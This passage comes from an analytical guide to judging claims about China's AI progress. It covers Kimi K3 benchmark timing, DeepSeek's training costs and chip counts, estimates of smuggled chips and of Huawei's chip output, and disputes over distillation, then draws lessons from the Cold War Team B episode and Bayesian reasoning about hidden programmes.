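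The word "truly" makes SemiAnalysis's claim very hard to disprove, because the firm could reply that K3 trailed two American models overall and so had still not "truly" reached the frontier. The firm had also used a single input to infer what Chinese companies could achieve, much as American analysts once inferred missiles from factory capacity, though this time the inference led to an underestimate. Its founder, Dylan Patel, said after the release that a very talented small team and strong research had made up for much of the chip shortage. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which suggests that the shortage was less severe than it looked.

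Other forecasts are harder to judge. Gordon wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of that year, and Amodei had reportedly expected to wait another six months for a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. K3 was not as powerful as Fable 5, so it did not disprove the first two forecasts, though Gordon treated it as proof that all three dates were too late. Trend lines that scaling01 drew after the release still put Chinese models at roughly Fable 5's level around March 2027. Amodei's forecast looks worse, because K3 did come close to the best American models on many tests.

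Underestimates can also do harm. Duncan explains that the American lead gives governments and companies time to strengthen their cyber defences before attackers everywhere have equally powerful tools. Officials who think they have until 2027 may start that work too late.

### What can be said on day 1, day 7 and day 30

Evidence about a new model tends to arrive in a predictable order, so a checker can decide in advance how much to believe at each stage.

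| Time since release | Evidence that usually exists | What it supported for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The developer's own results; early votes on Arena; a few hours of use | Moonshot says K3 trails the two best American models. Arena's voters prefer it for front-end coding. |
| Day 7 | Independent indexes; the first private tests; quick government tests of one or two dangerous abilities | K3 is close to the best American models at office work and everyday coding, but far behind at hacking and advanced mathematics. Overall it is probably three to six months behind. |
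| Day 30 and after | Tests on the downloaded weights, if the developer has published them; scores that combine many benchmarks; full government assessments | K3 was about five months behind when it came out. |

Government assessments can take about a month. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and CAISI published its full assessment on 17 July. The summary from NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, covers the model's abilities and how well it resisted attempts to hijack it or bypass its safeguards with prompts.

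Waiting a month isn't always possible and may not be necessary. Two days after K3's release, Moonshot's announcement alone was enough to show that America's lead was not gone. That week, scaling01 estimated the lead at about five months, which agreed with Epoch AI's scores from September. Early estimates can be good if they draw on many kinds of test and come with a range.

An early headline can be corrected in four steps, shown here with "China just erased America's AI lead":

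1. **Find the result behind it.** Here it was mainly Arena's ranking for front-end coding.
2. **Name the task and the models.** "China" becomes Kimi K3, and "AI lead" becomes front-end coding.
3. **Compare it with the developer's own claim.** Companies rarely undersell their products, so a headline that is more flattering than the company's announcement is probably wrong.
4. **Add what nobody has tested yet.** On 17 July this included cyber security.

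The result might be "Chinese model tops ranking for website coding, but its maker says it trails the best American models". It is duller than the original but would have needed no correction later. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* similarly described K3 as generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's benchmarks but behind Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol.

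If a headline describes a change, the starting point needs checking too. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (23 July 2026) reasonably put China "just a few months" behind, but added that the gap had been up to five years only what seemed like a moment ago. Epoch AI's largest figure for the lag since 2023 is 14 months. Starting from five years makes China's progress look far more sudden than it was.

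### Kimi K3 and its successor in autumn 2026

K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data at the start of September. Its score of 57 from Artificial Analysis is harder to compare with later scores because the company changed part of its index on 6 August and replaced the models that grade some of the answers.

On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. If GPT-6 Astra was at least as strong as July's Fable 5, as a newer flagship should be, the analysts who had not expected a Chinese model at Fable 5's level until 2027 were wrong by a few months, at least on this index.

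The October claims were again based on Moonshot's own results and an index score, and the company did not plan to release the weights until 4 November. Allegations that it had paid influencers are also a reason to discount enthusiastic posts from a model's first days. The comparison with OpenAI soon went out of date. On 17 November, 25 days after the announcement, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took second place on the index, according to Artificial Analysis.

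## Estimating chips, spending and copying from outside

Nobody outside a Chinese laboratory can test the model it will release next year. Analysts instead guess how good that model will be from the laboratory's chips, its money and the stronger models it can copy.

Inputs such as chips and spending are more useful for ruling things out than for predicting results. A company without enough chips for a huge training run can't carry one out, but two companies with the same chips can produce very different models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the relationship between training compute and performance is not well understood. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that, as methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters every year. At that rate, a developer could match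 today's best model in two years with a sixteenth of the compute. Patel and Kourabi's firm, SemiAnalysis, nevertheless underestimated Chinese laboratories in 2026 by reasoning from compute alone.

In January 2025, claims spread around the world that DeepSeek had trained a model to rival the best American ones for about $5.6 million, and that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

### What the $5.6 million covered

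The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with earlier American export rules. DeepSeek noted that the figure covered only V3's official training and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was also for V3, while the panic in January followed the release of R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

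An outsider can check whether the hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is around a third of an H800's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, and a sixth in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are believable. If DeepSeek had reported half a million hours, its chips would have had to run at over 90 per cent of even the 8-bit maximum, which would have been good reason to doubt the figure.

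DeepSeek's number was therefore credible, but many people misread it as the whole cost of developing the model. Nathan Lambert made this distinction in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He had first written that "the cited numbers are not yet true", but later explained that he mostly meant the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what it left out.

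Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Calling this the cost of V3 would be just as misleading, because DeepSeek shared the chips with its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and used them for other models, for customers and for trading. A better estimate lies in between. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that a final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a project uses. If that was true of V3, the compute for the whole project would have cost at least $28 million at the price DeepSeek assumed.

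Many commentators took the $5.6 million as proof that export controls had failed and that good AI doesn't need huge numbers of American chips. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that the first claim had some merit but the second was wrong. The cost of one training run is a poor guide to how many chips a company needs to find a method that works, or to serve millions of users afterwards.

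### How "Hopper" became "H100"

The estimate of 50,000 chips appeared in late 2024 in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an introduction to a translated interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The introduction gave "Dylan Patel's best guess" that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 Hopper chips, while the company had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 of the older A100s. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and two versions for China, the H800 and the weaker H20.

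In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because of export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, according to Fortune (2025). Al Jazeera's *China's DeepSeek faces questions over claims after shaking up global tech* pointed out that Wang gave no evidence.

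Whether or not Wang got the number from Patel, changing "Hopper" to "H100" made the claim much more serious. Hopper chips include the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed so that it could legally sell them to China, whereas a stock of 50,000 H100s would imply large-scale smuggling. The change also roughly doubled the implied computing power. A week later, Patel and colleagues objected that 50,000 Hoppers were "not the same as 50,000 H100". They put DeepSeek's stock at about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s on order. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but an H20 is only about 15 per cent as fast. If the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the whole stock could do the work of about 24,500 H100s.

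Later evidence suggests an even lower figure. In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the minutes put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 "H-series" chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek would therefore have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 in the spring of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with 50,000 H100s more than a year earlier.

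Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. Days after the remarks spread online, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). This makes the leak more likely to be genuine, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate. Liang was asking for money, so he had reason to stress a shortage of chips. The total may also leave out High-Flyer's chips, and a company with smuggled chips might not mention them to investors. There is still no published evidence for the claim of 50,000 H100s.

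### From chips to training compute

A stock of chips sets a limit on how large a model a company can train:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days at 40 per cent of that rate, 50,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

| Training run or stock of chips | Operations |
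|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, main stage of training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 chips for 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

Whether this fivefold difference matters depends on the question. President Biden's order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could have passed that threshold in 90 days. With 10,000, it would have completed less than a third of that number in the same time. Either number of chips would have been enough for the final training run of K3, the best Chinese model of summer 2026.

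The table also shows that the two claims about DeepSeek are compatible. Training V3 took about 2 per cent of the computing that 50,000 H100s could do in 90 days, so DeepSeek could have had a large secret stock of chips and still reported V3's training hours truthfully.

The estimates for individual models are uncertain too. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how much data it used for K3, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat. If Moonshot used twice as much, the estimate for K3 should double. Experiments also use computing capacity. If the final run is a fifth of a project's total computing, 10,000 chips running all year could support only about one project on the scale of K3.

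The type of chip matters as much as the number. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) for a run like K3's, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in five. Two clusters that headlines describe as having 50,000 chips could therefore differ about tenfold in speed.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents". They divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This makes the totals comparable but ignores differences in memory and software.

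The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

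The most thorough estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion method adds up chips that allegedly went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The final estimate combines the two, giving more weight to diversion.

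| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The overlap between the three ranges is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based its resale estimate partly on CNAS's method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the mistake probably affects all three.

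Epoch AI's diversion estimate also relies heavily on an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. These two cases account for almost nine tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

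The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent is detected, with 25 per cent as its central guess. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80 per cent detection rate and a million at 10 per cent.

Quoting only one end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips can give a misleading picture. By the end of 2025, China had legally bought or domestically made chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total AI computing power at the bottom of the range, a third at the central estimate and 57 per cent at the top. A speaker could cite the same report to claim either that most of China's AI computing power may be smuggled or that smuggling may supply only a fifth of it. Words like "up to" and "at least" may signal that a speaker is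 quoting one end, so it helps to check the other end and the central estimate.

Later trade records support the view that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities.

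None of the smuggling totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was generally legal before the American rule of November 2026. A company could have trained a model on the best American hardware without any smuggled chips.

### Estimates of Huawei's production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much slower, so they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. People can therefore make Huawei look stronger by citing chip counts or weaker by citing total computing power.

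The researchers estimated the number of chips from the supply of memory, Huawei's main bottleneck. They added up how many chips Huawei could equip from each source: ordinary memory made in China, a dwindling stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, smuggled memory and the small amount of high-bandwidth memory that Chinese factories produce. Their total matches a press report of what Huawei expects to ship. This only partly confirms the estimate, because half of the total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

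Uncertainty matters less when comparing Huawei with Nvidia than when estimating smuggling. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's, so the claim that Huawei is far behind holds throughout. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, that figure could stay around 1 per cent until 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire uses this gap to argue for keeping export controls.

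However, even a small share of Nvidia's output can be a lot of computing power. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips, available for much of a year, could support a project like K3 that relied mostly on Chinese hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, in 2026. That would be enough for several such projects if Huawei's customers didn't also need the chips for other work. There is good evidence that China cannot make nearly as many chips as America, but not that it cannot make enough to train a strong model.

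A country may also have chips that its developers struggle to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. However, Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found this technically feasible, though Meituan has not disclosed how long the training took, and the model is well below the frontier.

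Analysts can check these totals against estimates for large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American AI data centre. The estimate combines the power of the site's cooling equipment, estimated from satellite images, with company disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips.

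Even careful totals contain mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of the world's stock of AI chips by about a million H100-equivalents because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error was 5 per cent of the world total, but it was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China.

### The dispute over distillation

Counting a company's chips misses any help it gets from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3's reasoning. The dispute is about Chinese companies collecting answers from American models whose terms of service forbid it. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) calls this "adversarial distillation" and lists it among the ways the Chinese Communist Party seeks an advantage in AI.

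American accusations of copying have become more specific over time. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale.

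The Chinese government has rejected the accusations as groundless. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper about R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's account records can show who sent questions and how many, but not what the companies did with the answers, and outsiders can't inspect the records. A Chinese model introducing itself as ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying, because it could have picked that up from the chatbot text that now fills the web. The hardest thing to work out is how much of a model's ability came from copying. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, which only its developer could do.

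The number of exchanges doesn't settle this either. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million to DeepSeek, a tiny amount of text next to V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens. But Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with 800,000 examples from R1, so a few hundred thousand well-chosen answers might make a real difference, especially late in training.

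Forecasts of Chinese AI progress depend partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. A company that depends on copying can follow the leader cheaply, but it has nobody to copy once it catches up. Estimates based on its compute would also be too low, since American companies would have done part of the computation. If Chinese developers don't need the outputs of American models, blocking their accounts will slow them only a little, and they might take the lead with enough chips.

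There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories do more than copy. DeepSeek invented a way of storing a conversation that cuts the memory it needs by about 93 per cent, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Nobody could have obtained that design by asking an American chatbot questions. K3's lead in front-end coding shows that a Chinese model can beat, on at least one task, every American model it might have learned from. Neither example rules out heavy copying elsewhere. Liang said in the 2024 interview that the real gap between China and the United States was between "originality and imitation", and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

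Events in 2027 may provide a better test, because the United States has limited Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time as a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind, supporters of each measure will probably claim the credit. Comparing Chinese companies with one another could help separate the two effects. A chip shortage should hurt the companies with the fewest chips most, while losing access to American models' answers should also slow companies with plenty of chips.

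## Reasoning about programmes that cannot be seen

Tests can compare only models that developers have released. In June 2026 Alex Stamos, who thought Chinese developers might have very good unreleased models, told Axios that it was "arrogant and foolish" of Americans to assume their own were the best.

This suspicion is reasonable, since American companies hold back strong models too, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Stamos soon turned out to be right in one sense. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about a month later, so some version of it almost certainly existed in June, and it was better than any Chinese model then available. But it was still about five months behind the American frontier.

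It is much harder to assess the claim that China has a secret model as good as the best American ones. People who believe in one may treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Team B reasoned this way about Soviet weapons in 1976, after US intelligence agencies had underestimated Soviet missiles for years.

### The underestimates that led to Team B

After the missile gap turned out to be false, the agencies began to underestimate Soviet missile deployments. By one common count, the Soviet Union had 224 intercontinental missiles in 1965 and 1,440 in 1970. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, compares the agencies' forecasts with actual Soviet deployments and gives a slightly lower figure of 1,371 operational launchers for mid-1970.

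| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 in 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 in mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 in mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 in mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 in mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies were usually accurate about the next year or two, when they could see the launchers under construction. For later years they had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted, and they assumed that Moscow would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they wrote that they did not expect Moscow to try to match the American force. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had decided it needed more than 1,000 missiles. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, predicted only 600 to 900 for mid-1970.

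### Three panels and a "lawyer's brief"

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, proposed a competitive analysis, in which a second team would study the agencies' evidence and reach its own conclusions. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put the board off by suggesting that it first examine an estimate already in progress. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

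The board and the CIA set up three panels to study the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet aims. "Team B" usually means the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked panel members with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The panel's task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". Such a brief can be useful, but only if readers know what it is and someone competent argues the other side.

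Team B concluded that the Soviet Union had an "undeviating" commitment to dominating the world and that its leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It blamed the agencies' mistakes mainly on "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks the way one's own side does. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B wanted analysts to rely less on photographs and intercepted signals and pay more attention to "soft" evidence such as Soviet military writings.

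The panel set out to describe what the Soviet Union was striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success". But it made several forecasts about Soviet weapons, and even suggested that the Soviet Union might already have a weapon that nobody had seen.

### The missing anti-submarine system

The United States kept many of its nuclear missiles on submarines, which could survive a surprise attack as long as the Soviet navy could not find them. Navies mostly find submarines by sound. Since the mid-1960s Soviet scientists had also been working on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the earth's magnetic field. American intelligence agencies knew about the research but had seen no working system. In 1975 they concluded that the Soviet Union had "little potential" for finding or tracking submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

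Team B fairly objected that the agencies understood too little of the research to be so confident. But the panel went on to say that, given how much Moscow was spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some systems. The passage does not mention the simpler explanation that the research had not worked.

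Team B treated the failure to find hidden systems as a reason to suspect that they existed. But it presented them only as a possibility, asked for a review by neutral scientists, and insisted only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

### What silence does to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret system. If the system exists, they have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no sign of it, because intelligence agencies miss a great deal. If it doesn't exist, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They look and see nothing. The probability that the system exists is now

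(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.915 ≈ 6.6 per cent

Finding no evidence has lowered the probability that the system exists from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. It could have raised that probability only if analysts were more likely to find nothing when the system existed than when it didn't.

Missing evidence does occasionally point to a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. Without a secret project the scientists would have kept publishing, so their silence was good evidence of one. Team B gave no comparable reason why a lack of evidence for a Soviet anti-submarine system should suggest that one existed.

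The calculation also helps explain why secrecy seems so suspicious. Suppose the original 10 per cent was made up of an 8 per cent chance of an ordinary secret system, which analysts would detect half the time, and a 2 per cent chance of one so well hidden that they would never detect it. After they see nothing, the chance of an ordinary system falls to 4.4 per cent, while the chance of a perfectly hidden one rises to 2.2 per cent. Anyone who still believes in the system therefore has good reason to think it is better hidden than they had supposed, even though the total chance that it exists has fallen to 6.6 per cent.

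How much the probability falls depends on the quality of the search. If analysts would miss a real system only 5 per cent of the time, seeing nothing cuts the probability from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If they would miss it 94 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 9.5 per cent. Team B could reasonably have argued that American intelligence on Soviet research was so poor that finding nothing should have left the probability roughly where it was.

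Heavy Soviet spending was separate evidence that could justify a higher starting probability. But if analysts had put the chance of a working system at 40 per cent because of the spending, seeing no sign of one should still have lowered their estimate to about 30 per cent.

### How Team B's forecasts turned out

The clearest test of Team B's judgment concerns the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The agencies disagreed about whether Moscow intended it only for targets in Europe and Asia or also for attacks on the United States. Team B thought it could do both, and expected the Soviet Union to have built "perhaps 500" by early 1984.

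The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) reports a count of 253 Backfires by July 1983, based on satellite photographs of factories and airfields. At the production rate at the time, about 30 a year, there would have been roughly 268 by early 1984. Garthoff gives 235. The satellite count includes aircraft at the factory, at test centres and on display, which may account for some of the difference. On either figure, Team B's forecast was about twice the true number.

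The Soviet Union had built only 61 Backfires by mid-1976, including 17 in the previous year, and would have had to build nearly 60 a year to reach the forecast total of 500 in time. Team B had seen photographs of the factory expanding, but the Soviet Union never built more than 31 in a year. In June 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised President Carter not to raise the rate, which Team B could not have foreseen. But by then the factory was so far behind that it would have had to build more than 80 a year to meet the forecast. Total production did not reach about 500 until 1993.

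The CIA history describes several other forecasts and judgments that turned out badly.

| Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The newest Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought | Team B had overestimated their accuracy |
| The Soviet Union would field a mobile defence against ballistic missiles | It did not |
| The SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, would "continue apace", and Moscow might convert shorter-range SS-20s into more of them | Moscow deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
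| The needs of the civilian economy would not restrain Soviet forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |
| Within ten years Moscow might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament |

Garthoff is a strong critic of Team B, so this selection may not be entirely fair to it. The judgment about accuracy also came mainly from the separate panel on missiles, whose spokesman admitted that there was no data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the new missiles. But all these errors made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was, as one would expect from a team chosen for its sombre views.

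### The case for Team B

Team B still has defenders. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, wrote that the agencies' assessments had become "divorced from reality" and credited Team B with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat. The institute believes mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments of adversaries.

Some officials agreed with part of Team B's criticism at the time. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal CIA review of estimates going back to 1960, largely upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. It found that analysts had neglected Soviet military writings, which showed that Moscow had considered a strategy based on deterrence but dropped it in the mid-1960s. A closer reading of those writings might have led the agencies to expect a larger Soviet missile force.

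However, the reviewers wrote that Team B's own view of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented". They also rejected its suggestion that analysts had played down the missile build-up for political reasons, and its charge that mirror-imaging explained the analysts' doubts about Soviet anti-submarine research. Team B had found a real flaw in the old estimates, but this did not make its own estimates correct. For example, an analyst who wrongly assumes that a rival wants only deterrence can still be right that the rival has no secret anti-submarine system.

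The Senate committee examined the procedure, not which side had judged the Soviet Union correctly. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and praised the two technical panels, which had a genuine exchange with the agencies' analysts. But it concluded that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet aims had "predetermined" the result. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked a one-sided account of the exercise to the press.

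A predetermined conclusion may be true, but it adds no evidence. If a panel would have reached the same conclusion whether or not Moscow wanted to dominate the world, its conclusion should not change anyone's estimate of what Moscow wanted.

### What Soviet officials said later

In the early 1990s John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, interviewed Soviet generals, officials and weapons designers for a Pentagon contractor. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the findings, which contradict parts of both Team B's view and the agencies' earlier view.

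Team B was wrong to think that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded that the country could not win one even by striking first. At an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there said Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button as part of the exercise. Team B, however, saw no reason to doubt that Soviet civil defence could keep casualties to an acceptable level, and put Moscow's goal at under 10 million.

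In the 1960s the agencies wrongly thought that Moscow would be content with a smaller force than the American one. Soviet leaders sought superiority, especially in numbers of intercontinental missiles, partly because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead and might strike first.

Both sides in Washington had also treated the size of the Soviet arsenal as a guide to what Soviet leaders wanted. According to the interviews, the arms industry strongly influenced how many weapons the country built. It sometimes delivered more than the armed forces had asked for, and resisted cuts that would eliminate jobs.

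Former officials may misremember events or want to make themselves look peaceful. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that the arms industry had mattered so much. But the interviews are better evidence of Soviet thinking than either side had in 1976.

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis based on the same interviews, faults both camps in the American debate for refusing to accept that much of their evidence was ambiguous. Hines recalls that they attacked people who pointed this out even more fiercely than they attacked each other. Hines also admits overstating Soviet readiness for a conventional war in the early 1980s to counter colleagues who thought Moscow would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Some officials then took this as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack.

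### Traces of a hidden AI programme

If China had a secret frontier model, outsiders might notice the electricity use, the chips, the staff or the effects on Chinese products. As the Bayes calculation shows, such a sign is evidence of a secret programme only if it is more likely to appear when one exists than when none does. Finding no signs is reassuring only if outsiders would probably have noticed them had there been a programme.

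By a rough estimate, a Chinese organisation that secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute as Kimi K3 would need about 77,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days. Each chip might use around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of about 108 megawatts. That is roughly the average consumption of 90,000 American homes.

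A site of this size would be hard to hide because satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment, as they have at Huawei's similarly sized data centre in Inner Mongolia. But the pictures can't show whether the computers inside are training a secret model or answering customers' questions. The organisation could also divide the work among several sites, or use a third as many chips and take nine months. Power is therefore good evidence of how much computing a country could be doing in large data centres, but poor evidence of its purpose.

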